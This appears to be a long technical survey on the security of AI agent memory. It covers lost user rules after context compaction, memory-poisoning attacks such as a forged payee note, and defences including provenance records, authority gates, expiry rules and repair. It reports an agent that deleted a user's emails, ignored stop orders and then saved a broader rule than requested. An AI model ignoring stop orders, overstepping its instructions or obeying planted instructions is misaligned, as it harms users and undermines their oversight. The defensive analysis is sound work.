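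A single large tool result, such as a long list of emails, can take the context from below this threshold past the window's limit. OpenClaw then compacts the context without the extra turn. The guide recommends doubling the reserve from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens, which moves the save to 156,000 tokens and leaves more room for a large result. It isn't known which kind of compaction occurred in Yue's session. Even in the normal kind, the agent has to recognise that the user's rule is worth saving.

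The agent also ignored three new orders to stop, which the lost instruction does not explain. OpenClaw's harness recognises certain stop phrases without relying on the model's judgement, but only if a message matches one exactly. Version 2026.2.24 added more phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the three orders Yue had typed (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes do not mention the incident. They also don't list Yue's other order, "Stop don't do anything", so similar wording might still fail.

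Another change to OpenClaw, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, lets the agent's owner choose which sections of AGENTS.md the harness restores to the context after a compaction. This protects rules in that file, but Yue's rule was only in the chat.

After the incident, the agent apologised and saved a permanent rule to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. According to VelvetShark, the rule also banned bulk operations without approval. The rule was more durable than the original request and much broader, since that request had been about one inbox. OpenClaw loads the memory file containing the rule in every session, so the rule could also affect tasks unrelated to email.

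### How much harm is on record

The loss of Yue's emails is the only reported loss in these cases linked to a standing rule disappearing or persisting, and the evidence for that link is mainly Yue's own account. The demonstrations on ChatGPT and Bedrock involved no outside victims. Microsoft documented attempts but did not measure their effects, and nobody has shown that an altered instruction file caused any of TrapDoor's damage.

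The lack of documented victims could mean that most planted instructions fail. The low compliance rates that Khodayari and colleagues found suggest this, at least for the crude instructions that make up most of their sample. But successful attacks would also be hard to notice. In Unit 42's demonstration, the user got the correct booking and saw no sign of the leak. Someone whose assistant favours a particular bank has no unaffected assistant to compare it with, and may have forgotten the button they clicked weeks earlier.

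The companies that run assistants could measure this better than outsiders can. They could search saved memories for the prompts that Microsoft found, count how many users have them, and compare how often the assistant recommends the promoted company to those users and to similar users without the memory. They could also take a sample of affected accounts and rerun the same requests without the planted memory, which would separate its effect from the user's existing interest in the company.

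Accidents like Yue's are easier to recognise because users know which rules they set and can see when an agent breaks one. Users don't know about planted rules, so public reports probably undercount persistent planted rules more than lost user rules.

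## Auditing the rules an agent has picked up

To audit an agent's rules, an auditor needs to know where each one came from and can't tell this from the memory's text alone. An entry such as "reports name Company B as payee" may record the user's wish, a supplier's genuine notice or a forgery, and the wording can be identical in all three cases. The harness therefore has to record each rule's origin when the rule first arrives and keep that record through every later rewrite.

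### What to record about each rule

An audit needs seven facts about each rule. The table lists them for two examples, a user's request to see drafts and an imported note that names a new payee.

| Field | User's rule | Imported note |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Show me the draft before sending" | "Company B is the payee in all future reports" |
| Issuer | The user | Unknown author |
| Channel | Chat message | Imported file |
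| Scope | All outgoing emails, until the user changes it | All future reports (claimed, not confirmed) |
| Adopted | Session 1, turn 2 | Session 1, turn 5 |
| Replaced | Nothing | Company A, the payee in the user's records |
| Rewrites | None | Shortened to "User pays Company B" in a summary |

Whoever issued a rule often did not write the memory entry that contains it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes keeping a record of each entry's content, writer, time and trust level. The record also includes digital fingerprints of the entry's source and of the prompt at the time, and a list of the earlier entries that influenced it. A cryptographic signature over the whole record reveals any later change. But if an agent summarises an imported note, the agent is the writer of the new entry, and only the list of earlier entries leads back to the note.

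Users rarely spell out a rule's scope, and agents tend to apply rules more broadly than intended. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorised only one, and the other was to message someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also stated that outside messages needed sign-off, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. It is therefore worth asking the user once whether "sending" covers chat messages as well as emails, and storing the answer with the rule.

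The "replaced" field matters most for the payee, because Company B looks like ordinary data unless the reader can see that the money used to go to Company A. Ouyang and Hou's record has no such field, although their log keeps a marker with a reason whenever someone deletes an entry.

A search for the original sentence will miss the reworded and partial copies that *MemoryDojo* counts. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) covers work showing that unsafe content can keep influencing an agent after the original wording is gone. Each version of a rule therefore needs a link to the previous one.

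### Four moments for a check

A harness can check a rule when the agent first reads it, when the context is compacted, when the rule is written to memory, and when it is retrieved in a later session. Later checks can use more information about how the agent is about to apply the rule, but less about the rule's origin unless the harness recorded it.

| Moment | What a check can verify | What is already lost |
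|---|---|---|
| Reading | Wording, channel, time and source address | Nothing, but the text may be false |
| Compaction | Whether the summary matches the history it replaces | Role labels within the summary, and soon the history itself |
| Memory write | Which entries are new or different | The source, if the writer saw only a summary or a reply |
| Retrieval | Whether the rule fits the current request and action | Everything the harness did not record earlier |

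When the agent reads the two rules, the harness can distinguish them without a model, because the request about drafts came through the chat box and the note came from a file. This doesn't establish whether the payee has changed. The channel can also mislead, as when "Summarize with AI" links put a company's words into the user's own message. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation of tool output in the agents it examined, and suggests attaching provenance labels to pieces of the context.

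At compaction, a program can search the summary for the exact wording of the draft rule and restore it if it is missing. A weakened version, such as "user likes to review emails", is harder to catch because it has to be compared with the original. The summary may also contain the line "User pays Company B". While the old history is still available, a checker can trace this line to the imported note and label it. Once the harness discards the history, the line looks like something the user said.

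The harness can compare the memory store before and after a write. *MemSecBench* does this in its tests, where a program confirms that a write succeeded and a model then examines only the entries that changed. This exposes writes that the agent never mentioned to the user, so it would catch the payee. It would not catch the loss of the draft rule, because a rule that nobody saved produces no change in the store. To detect that loss, the checker needs a separate list of the user's rules.

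A check at retrieval can take into account what the agent is about to do, which earlier checks could not. If the agent is about to send an email, the harness can check whether the user has been shown the draft. If the agent is writing a report, the harness can check who issued the payee rule, but only if an earlier check recorded the issuer.

### Why protected storage needs an authority check

A protected store such as Constraint Pinning restores the payee note as faithfully as the draft rule if both get into it.

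Signing memory entries doesn't solve this problem. Ouyang and Hou simulated three kinds of memory attack with fixed agent behaviour, so each defence either always worked or always failed. Signatures stopped entries from unregistered writers, but not poisoned entries that came through a route the system accepted or that the agent wrote itself after reading hostile material. In the last case, the signature correctly proves that the agent wrote the entry, and so helps preserve a rule the user never set.

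Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this change of apparent origin "provenance laundering" in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In one test, a small model summarised outside content as if it were user history or an established workflow in 99% of cases, but the attack succeeded in only 8%.

Their remedy is a rule that rewriting must never raise authority. If a claim $q$ in memory rests on observations $o_1, \dots, o_n$, then

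$$\mathrm{auth}(q) \le \min_i \mathrm{auth}(o_i)$$

unless the user has confirmed that particular claim. A summary that combines the user's request for a report with the imported note can use the user's authority for the request, but the payee has only the authority of the note. Before each action, a program compares the authority of the supporting memories with the risk of the action. Outside content is enough to justify reading something, while a payment needs the user's confirmation.

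With correct labels, this gate blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed all confirmed ones in the main tests. That result follows largely from the design, since the gate blocks anything without a recorded confirmation, so the tests with damaged labels are more informative. When 20% of the provenance labels were missing, the gate still blocked the attacks but allowed only 81% of legitimate actions. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 9% of attacks succeeded.

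The labels also have to be kept outside the memory text. Searching laundered summaries for signs of their source did not stop the attacks, because the signs were gone. Asking the summariser to mention sources, without a gate to enforce them, did not help either. In one set of 30 attacks, 97% succeeded with such mentions and 87% without them.

Ouyang and Hou's system tracks an entry's origins through several rewrites. Each link between an old entry and a new one is weighted by how strongly the old one influenced the new one, and distrust passes along every link above a threshold. In one scripted schedule, the weights for five successive rewrites were 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, distrust would pass through the first four rewrites but not the fifth. By default, the system trusts any entry with no link above the threshold, so it treats an entry whose source it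 failed to find the same as one whose source is known to be good. Treating everything in the context as an influence avoids this, but marks many harmless entries as suspect.

According to the summary in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), Louck (2026) proved in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that no defence based on an entry's content or chain of derivation is sound if attackers can disguise the entry's origin, for example by passing the entry through the agent's own summaries. The system has to set the origin when it writes the entry. This is a reason to check entries early rather than ask a model to reconstruct their history later.

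For payments, Ouyang and Hou add a rule for each sensitive detail. The recipient, for example, may come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside note. They tested this on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. Without a defence, the attack succeeded once and the agent completed two of the user's tasks. A gate that refused suspect payments stopped the attack, and the agent completed four tasks. When the gate instead replaced the suspect recipient with the one on a trusted bill, the agent completed five. The benchmark supplied the trusted bill details, which a real product would have to get from a bank or an accounts system.

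Both designs can miss the payee note if the developer classes report-writing as low-risk. The gate then lets the agent name Company B in a report, and an employee who reads it may make the payment. To close this gap, the developer would need to treat the payee field as sensitive wherever it appears.

### Filters that judge content

Many products rely on filters that inspect an entry's wording before storing it. Gao and colleagues tested such filters on 1,227 cases of three types. A direct attack stores one openly harmful entry. A combined attack spreads its content over several entries that look harmless separately, such as three remarks that together direct the agent to a hostile server. A triggered attack stores an instruction that matters only in a certain situation, such as copying an outsider on the monthly financial report. The table shows how often the poisoned memory changed the agent's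 behaviour, averaged over ten models:

| Defence | Direct | Combined | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check at the write | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Model as judge at the write | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Several defences together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the design of write filters keeps them from detecting combined and triggered attacks. This is convincing for combined attacks, since the filter checks entries one at a time and each is harmless on its own. Ranking at retrieval worked better against combined attacks, probably because such an attack fails if even one piece is missing.

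The argument is weaker for triggered attacks. The instruction to copy an outsider on a report is fully visible when the agent stores it, even though it takes effect later. The judge model cut triggered attacks by 75% and direct ones by 73%, so it worked about equally well on both. More triggered attacks still got through, partly because they succeeded more often to begin with. The imported payee note is a triggered attack, and a good judge might well catch it.

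The defences in the table hardly affected normal use, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed within one percentage point of the original 94%. But those tasks involved no poisoned update, so they give little indication of how often a filter would reject a genuine update, such as a supplier's real change of bank.

False statements that contain no instructions are even harder to detect. Karunanidhi, who develops a memory system called Aegis, added 360 false memories to a standard memory test, about 1.2% of the stored text. One of them gave the wrong number of playlists in the user's music account. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The system's filter, which detects 83% of indirect prompt injections, rejected none of the 360 because nothing in their wording showed that they were false.

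Aegis also ranks memories by source, adding a bonus for trusted channels to the similarity score. With weights $w_s$ for similarity and $w_t$ for trust, an ordinary trusted memory outranks an untrusted one only if the latter's advantage in similarity is below

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

where 0.7 is the difference between their trust scores. With the default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, this margin is 0.175. The false memories imitated the wording of the questions and gained 0.32, so the ranking had no detectable effect. After Karunanidhi changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, the margin rose to 0.544 and accuracy recovered to 47.5%.

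In another test, which involved no attack and in which the true answers had arrived through an untrusted channel, the stronger setting reduced accuracy from 86% to 4% because the system no longer retrieved any of the entries that contained the answers. Karunanidhi argues that no weight would work well, though the experiment covered only two, and proposes limiting the share of retrieved memories that may come from untrusted sources, a design nobody has tested yet.

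### Shadow memory and isolated tool output

Other defences change what the agent or its monitor sees during a session. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a small second model that keeps notes on the user's intent, suspicious content and signs of known attacks. The agent never sees these notes. Before each action, the second model updates them and then approves or rejects the action using only the notes.

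The shadow memory reduced the average success rate of injections in tool output to at most 0.7%, from between 49% and 59% depending on the agent's model. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. Without training, the same small model rejected so many actions that the agent completed only 5% of harmless tasks, compared with 62% when it had no defence.

Shadow notes could help with the draft rule, since they would remain after a compaction that removed the rule from the agent's own context, though the tests did not cover this. They offer much less against an old payee rule, because they start out empty and would hold no record of the suspicious file behind a rule from last month. The researchers also exclude memory poisoning from the threats they address. The notes are vulnerable to false explanations too. In a separate test with a hostile user who could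 read them, 25% of attacks succeeded, in some cases because the user made plausible claims that nothing in the session could confirm or refute.

Isolation keeps raw tool output out of the main context altogether. In Wen, Xiao and colleagues' *AgentSys* (2026), the main agent specifies which pieces of information it needs before it sees a page or file. A temporary worker agent reads the material and returns only those pieces in a fixed format. The full system also vets any risky action by a worker and removes instructions from suspicious output. These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model:

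| Design | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Isolation alone | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
| IsolateGPT | 0% | 6.3% |

CaMeL and IsolateGPT are earlier designs that separate trusted planning from untrusted content more strictly. They stopped every attack, but the agent lost more than half of its usefulness.

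Isolation would remove the part of the payee note that applies to future reports. If the main agent asks only for an amount and a payee, there is no field for "all future reports", so those words never reach the context, the summary or the memory. The name Company B would still get through because it fits the payee field. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that text fields can still contain an attacker's content. The current report might be wrong, but later ones would be safe unless the agent also saved the name.

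### Whether any filter could be right every time

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. An attacker can lie about any of these, for example by claiming that the finance department has approved Company B, and following the note would be right if the claim were true.

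Their proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent. In one, the supplier really has changed its payee. In the other, an attacker has forged an identical notice. The agent has to act on both with the same probability $p$, so it makes a mistake with probability $p$ in the forged case and $1-p$ in the genuine one:

$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. Fei and colleagues' limit for summaries gives the same result when an attacker imitates genuine notices perfectly.

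The proof is sound, but as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make clear, it applies only if such a pair of situations exists. Extra verification can remove the pair. For example, calling the supplier on a known number would distinguish the genuine notice from the forged one. The argument does not apply to a check of the draft rule, because the harness can record whether it showed the user a draft and whether the user approved it.

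The proof also treats the two errors alike, although their costs can differ greatly. Suppose that delaying a genuine change costs \$50 and paying a forged account costs \$10,000. If a share $r$ of such notices is forged, blocking them all is cheaper whenever

$$r > \frac{50}{50 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.5\%$$

A company could reasonably block every unconfirmed change of payee and accept the delays. The argument rules out a perfect filter that works from text alone, but strict rules are still possible for a few high-risk actions if there is some way to confirm exceptions, often by asking the user.

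### Review by users

Users know things that no filter does. The owner of the music account may know that the number of playlists is wrong, and the person who pays the supplier may know that nobody announced a change. A visible list of memories lets them use this knowledge, but only if they look at it and the entries are detailed enough. For example, "Company B replaced Company A after a file import on 3 March" gives a reader more reason for suspicion than "User pays Company B".

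Users are unlikely to check an agent's memory when the agent writes to it silently, as often happened in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests. Reading the agent's replies is a poor substitute for reviewing its actions and memory. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, the visible reply looked harmless in 95% of successful attacks.

An approval prompt before every memory write would end silent writes, but users would soon stop reading the prompts. If an agent saves 20 entries a week and one in 1,000 is hostile, the user would see about one hostile entry a year. No study seems to have measured how often people approve a planted memory under such conditions, and Xu and colleagues list confirmation fatigue among the things they did not test.

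Asking the user only when an outside rule is about to affect something important would mean far fewer prompts. The number would also depend on the gate's design. When Ouyang and Hou's gate removed suspect text and let the agent try again, it refused an average of 5.2 actions per task, because the agent often repeated the same request. If each refusal had produced a prompt, the user would have faced about five prompts per task. The version that substituted a trusted recipient refused only 0.3 actions per task.

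For the payee, a useful prompt would show the old name, the new name and the file that led to the change, and would keep the old name in place until the user answers. A vague question such as "Save this preference?" could do more harm than good, because the user might approve Company B by mistake. The record would then correctly show the user's confirmation, and the rule would pass every later check of authority.

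## Expiring and removing rules

A user's confirmation settles who set a rule but not how long it should last. *MemSecBench* illustrates this with an invented case in which an attacker plants temporary payment details, valid until 30 June, in a supplier's PDF. The agent reads the document in May and stores the details without the date. In July it sends a payment to an account no longer in use. A genuine notice would have led to the same mistake, because dropping the end date turned a temporary instruction into a standing rule.

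### Four ways for a rule to end

A rule can end when its task or session closes, when a time limit passes, when nobody reconfirms it, or when a newer rule replaces it.

Expiring a rule when its task ends matches the rule's lifetime most closely to its purpose, but the harness has to detect when the task is over. That is easy for a single session and hard for a job that takes months, such as buying a house. A program can enforce a time limit without interpreting the rule, but the limit is a guess. If a user approves something for a two-day job and the limit is 30 days, the agent keeps the approval for four weeks too long.

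Under reconfirmation, a rule ends unless someone entitled to set it says it should continue. A timer that restarts each time the rule is used, as Copilot Memory's may, does not count as reconfirmation. Replacing a rule with a newer one needs no expiry date, but the memory system has to identify that the two rules concern the same matter and check that whoever set the newer one was entitled to change the older one.

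| Rule | Example | Suitable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Keep replies short | The user states a newer preference |
| Permission | Publish this release without asking | The task closes, with a time limit as a backstop |
| Prohibition | Never email clients directly | Whoever set the ban lifts it |
| Routing instruction | Send payments to Company A | Someone confirms a new destination |

An outdated preference does little damage, and the user will usually notice it. A permission is most dangerous once it is no longer needed, because the agent can still act on it and nobody is watching for that. Time limits work badly for payment-routing instructions, because the payments still have to go somewhere after the limit passes. If a routing instruction expires, the agent should stop and ask instead of picking another destination from its memory.

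Even for preferences, always following the newest one is risky. *CAPTURE* (2026) argues that no fixed rule based on recency or source can both accept genuine changes and reject poisoned ones. Trusting every update lets anyone who reaches an agent's memory change its behaviour, while distrusting updates stops the agent from learning. The paper's method, a trained model that estimates whether a change is authentic, did better at both tasks, but its advantage over a simple source filter was unclear against attackers who adapted to the model.

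### When a newer rule fails to replace an older one

Many memory systems mark an outdated rule as invalid but keep it as a record. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents still act on such rules. Each of their nine scenarios paired an old policy that allowed a harmful action with a newer one that banned it. In one, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. The researchers asked the memory system an ordinary question about the subject, passed whatever it returned to one of nine models, and had the model choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

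Graphiti returned the old policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 hides expired entries by default, but did the same once the researchers switched that filter off. In these two set-ups, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Removing the entries marked as outdated before they reached the model reduced the rate to zero. An instruction to disregard outdated facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated.

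The filter works only if the system has marked the old policy and the application can read the mark. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee (another open-source memory system) stored both policies and marked neither in any scenario. Graphiti marked the old policy in four scenarios. Zep, which uses the same engine as Graphiti, marked it in six but did not pass the mark on to the application.

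Shen and colleagues also built a guard that compares the retrieved records and withholds the older of two that conflict. In the tests with ordinary text, it wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records. An early version used the order of the search results to estimate which record was older. On one system, that version kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. If the final version can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

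### Why copying defeats a simple time limit

Suppose that a memory system deletes every entry 30 days after it was written. In each 30-day period, the agent rewrites a certain rule into a new entry with probability $q$, for example while condensing its notes, and the new entry gets a fresh date. To outlast $k$ limits, the rule needs $k$ rewrites in a row, so if the periods are independent,

$$P(\text{survives } k \text{ periods}) = q^k$$

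These are the results for two illustrative values of $q$:

| Limits passed | $q = 0.3$ | $q = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 51% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 26% |
| 12 | under 0.001% | 6.9% |

The rule's average lifetime is $30/(1-q)$ days, which is about 43 days for $q = 0.3$ and 150 days for $q = 0.8$. At $q = 0.8$, 69 of 1,000 agents would still have the rule after about a year, despite a 30-day limit. *MemoryDojo* found that copies are common in some memory systems, but it reports shares of retrievals, which don't give a value for $q$.

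The calculation assumes at most one copy exists at a time. If the agent can make several, the rule may never disappear. Suppose each entry leaves two copies with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, independently of the others. The probability $s$ that the rule eventually disappears then satisfies $s = 0.4 + 0.6s^2$. The relevant solution is the smaller one, $s = 2/3$, so the rule has a one in three chance of lasting indefinitely.

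The remedy is to have each copy inherit the earliest end date among its sources:

$$\mathrm{end}(c) = \min_i \mathrm{end}(s_i)$$

The rule then ends on its original date, whatever the value of $q$. Xu and colleagues' limit on authority has the same form. Similarly, in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), entries that the agent derives from a doubtful source inherit its low trust.

Inheritance can also delete too much. If the agent merges a permanent preference and a 30-day permission into one note, the preference disappears with the permission, so the harness should store each rule separately. The harness also has to recognise copies. Zep warns on its blog that a rewritten entry can remain after its source is gone, and that every rewrite has to preserve the record of origin. Copies made through the agent's actions are even harder to recognise. If the agent follows an instruction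 to pay Company B and later notes from the payment history that the user pays Company B, the new entry has no textual link to the instruction.

### Gradual forgetting under attack

Instead of deleting entries on a fixed date, a system can lower their weight so that searches return them less often. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe a system called DREAM that multiplies each memory's similarity score by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Between tasks, it adds a little random noise to each memory's vector and flags memories that respond unusually. Those lose weight in each cycle:

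$$w(t+1) = w(t)\,e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,(1 + ks)(1 - c)$$

Here $s$ is how suspicious the memory looks, $c$ is a score for how useful it has been, and $\lambda_0$ and $k$ are constants. Suspicion speeds up the decay and past usefulness slows it down.

Liu and colleagues report that DREAM cut the success of backdoor attacks by over 95%. These attacks rely on trigger phrases that an attacker has tuned for retrieval, which may leave odd traces in the vectors that a plainly worded note about a new payee might not. Two of the three terms in the test for unusual responses depend on the same number, the similarity between a vector and its noisy version, so the three together give less evidence than three separate signals would. A planted rule that helps the agent finish its tasks, like the ones in *MemHarmBench*, could also receive a high $c$ and hardly decay.

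*Forget to Improve* (2026) tested agents that have to discard memories to stay within a storage budget. When the agent kept only the memories that seemed most valuable, attacks succeeded about 80% of the time, no less often than when it kept everything. Adding a check on each memory's source brought the rate close to zero, and planted memories that were already stored fell to a fifth of their former presence within three rounds.

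In *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026), a memory loses weight each time it is a candidate for retrieval but the system selects another. The retrieval rate for poisoned memories was 0.097 with the component that manages this and other changes to memories, and 0.158 without it. But a memory that never becomes a candidate keeps its weight. A planted rule about tax would therefore still have its full weight when the user mentioned tax after months of conversations about other things.

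*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* also lowers trust in older entries, as part of a defence that includes content filters. All four designs combine forgetting with some other check, so their results don't show how much age alone contributes. Nobody appears to have tested a plain time limit against planted rules, or compared limits of different lengths.

### Whether permissions should lapse and prohibitions stay

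One proposal is that permissions should lapse by default while prohibitions stay until someone revokes them, because a prohibition that lapses too early can do more harm. If a permission lapses too early, the agent asks a question it didn't need to ask. Without a prohibition, it may do something the user wanted to prevent, such as deleting files or sending an email.

The results in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* support the first half of the proposal. Most of the old policies that misled agents were permissions, and an enforced end date would have kept them out of the context even if the system had failed to detect that they had been replaced. Shen and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which an old ban competes with a newer permission. No experiment seems to have compared the proposed default with any alternative.

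Letting permissions expire also makes more work for users. An agent with 20 permissions that each last 30 days would need about 243 renewals a year, or nearly five a week, on top of any other approval prompts. Ending each permission when its task ends would avoid most of these requests, since few people need to renew permission for a finished task.

The second half of the proposal fails when an attacker sets the prohibition. Suppose an imported note forbids a coding agent to tell its user about security problems in a certain software package. Under the proposal, this ban would stay until the user revoked it, but the user doesn't know it exists. The agent would at least ask the user about an expired permission, but it wouldn't mention the problems covered by the ban. The ban would also remove a safeguard that sometimes works, which is the agent's own warnings. In Gadgil and colleagues' tests,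 for example, Claude Opus 4.7 told its user about a planted credit-card rule.

A default based on a rule's wording would not help much, because an attacker could phrase permissions as prohibitions. Under one planted rule in MemSecBench, a smart-home agent is to share the status of the household's devices, including locks and cameras, with an after-sales group without asking again. The last part could be worded as a ban on asking for confirmation, but it would still give the agent more freedom.

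A better default would depend on who set the rule and what it does. A ban that the user or operator set on the agent's own actions should stay until they lift it or until a stated event, such as the signing of a contract. A rule from any other source should not become permanent without confirmation, whether it allows or forbids something. Rules that limit what the agent may tell or ask the user need the most care, and the harness should show them to the user in full before storing them. Operators can have good reasons for some of these, such as keeping prices confidential, but they can put those rules in the system message instead of the agent's memory.

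### Removing a rule and its copies

Deletion works well when someone knows which entry to delete and the rule has not spread. When Gao and colleagues removed the known poisoned entry from the store and reran the same request, more than 90% of the answers that had followed it became clean.

An agent has more difficulty when it must find the entry itself. MemSecBench gave agents with poisoned memories a general request to clean up, without saying what was wrong. On average, the rule was gone afterwards in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but only 56.1% were complete repairs, in which the agent also kept all the legitimate memories that the test required. The results depended on the whole set-up. With A-MEM as the memory system and GPT-5.5 as the model, the share of complete repairs was 93% for OpenClaw and 24% for Hermes.

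To remove copies of a rule, the harness has to use its records to trace the rule from the original to every entry, summary and action that depended on it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method that works this way. It deletes the faulty memories, follows the recorded links to whatever they influenced, keeps anything that also has a clean source, and reruns only the steps that the final answer needs.

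They tested it on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks that had gone wrong because of faulty memories, some poisoned and others merely outdated or mixed up. Most methods, including theirs, received a list of the faulty entries. The table shows how often each produced the right answer, how often a repaired failure came back when the same request was repeated, and how many harmless memories remained:

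| Repair | Right answer | Failure returned | Harmless memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Delete every retrieved memory | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Follow the links, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Follow the links, rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% |

Rerunning nearly everything made the repair last longest, but it took 24 model calls per task instead of about six. A full erasure leaves no faulty memory, so the repeated failures after it (19.7%) must have another cause, such as the loss of information that the task needed.

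The table gives little evidence about copies. The tasks contained 143 memories that might have been derived from a fault. The method quarantined none of them, and it kept 141 because they also had a clean source. Wang and colleagues deliberately made the check lenient, so one clean source saves an entry even if it supports only part of the content. For example, a summary that combined the user's own request with a planted payee could pass.

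*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) makes the opposite assumption. It withdraws everything derived from a deleted entry and restores items only after rebuilding and checking them. This is safer if the record of links is complete, but the agent has to work without those memories in the meantime. Neither method can find a copy whose link is missing, so *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting a recovery list the copies they repaired and tested and the ones they couldn't reach.

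Some planted rules are stored in the same memory entry as information the user needs. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memories, includes a test with 30 planted entries. Of seven clean-up procedures, deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, scoring 0.64 out of 1. But none of the procedures that kept the legitimate information intact removed any of the rules embedded in trusted entries. The paper's own tool sets suspected cases aside for a person to review. The test is small, and its developer also wrote the software that did well on it.

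If the copies can't be traced, the owner can restore a snapshot from before the agent read the hostile text. This removes every later copy in the store, labelled or not, along with everything legitimate the agent has saved since. If the agent saves $r$ entries a week and the snapshot is $T$ weeks old, the owner loses up to $rT$ entries. At 20 entries a week, an owner who discovers the rule after six weeks loses up to 120.

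Restoring a snapshot may also undo changes to the rules themselves. A permission the user withdrew after the snapshot would return, and a prohibition added since then would be lost. The owner should therefore reapply all changes the user made after the snapshot, working from the original messages rather than the agent's summaries. The owner also needs to know when the agent was exposed to the planted rule, because a snapshot taken after that date contains the rule, and one taken long before it discards good entries unnecessarily. A rollback cannot undo emails the agent has already sent or payments it has made.

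Research on recovery is recent. *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. MemSecBench and Wang and colleagues' paper, both published in the following two months, report success rates.

### Cleaning up a running context

Restoring the memory store does not correct a session already under way. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that faulty reasoning can remain in the model's context window after the database has been restored to an earlier state. The user can rewind the conversation, start a new one or restate the intended behaviour.

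Rewinding cuts the context back to a point before the agent read the instruction. This keeps the earlier work and removes the instruction along with any replies that followed it, which the model might otherwise imitate. But the user has to know where the instruction entered the context. If the harness has compacted the context since then, it also needs a saved copy of the full history, because the summary may still contain the instruction.

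Starting a fresh session requires no such knowledge and clears the whole context. However, the user loses all the working detail of the task, and the injected instruction can return through memory or files that the harness loads at the start. A handover note from the old session could also carry the instruction across.

Restating the intended rule is the easiest option and loses nothing, but it leaves the unwanted text in place. In Ding and colleagues' tests of long coding sessions, a short exchange near the end of the context restored a model's usual manner. Restating a specific rule was less reliable in the laboratory version of the inbox accident. No experiment seems to have compared rewinding, restarting and restating on the same injected instruction. Until one does, restating seems reasonable for a forgotten formatting rule but too weak for an instruction that sends data or money to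 a stranger.

If the owner cleans the store while the affected session is still running, the agent may write the rule back from its context. It is safer to stop the session first, then clean the memory and files, and then open a new session. *After-DeleteBench*, a benchmark described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), separately measures whether an agent can reconstruct deleted content, put it back into memory, and recall it in a later session. For comparison, it includes agents that never saw the content, since an agent might produce the same answer by guessing.

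### OWASP's guidance and the controls in memory products

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts worked on the list. The list's sixth entry, ASI06, covers memory and context poisoning.

The entry's co-lead explains the reasoning in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), using an attack on Claude Code that Cisco researchers found. A developer copied a project and approved the installation of a software package, which planted instructions in the agent's persistent memory and global settings. The instructions affected other projects and survived a restart. Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. That gives a planted memory less authority but does not make it expire sooner,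 and the post gives no advice on how long a memory should last.

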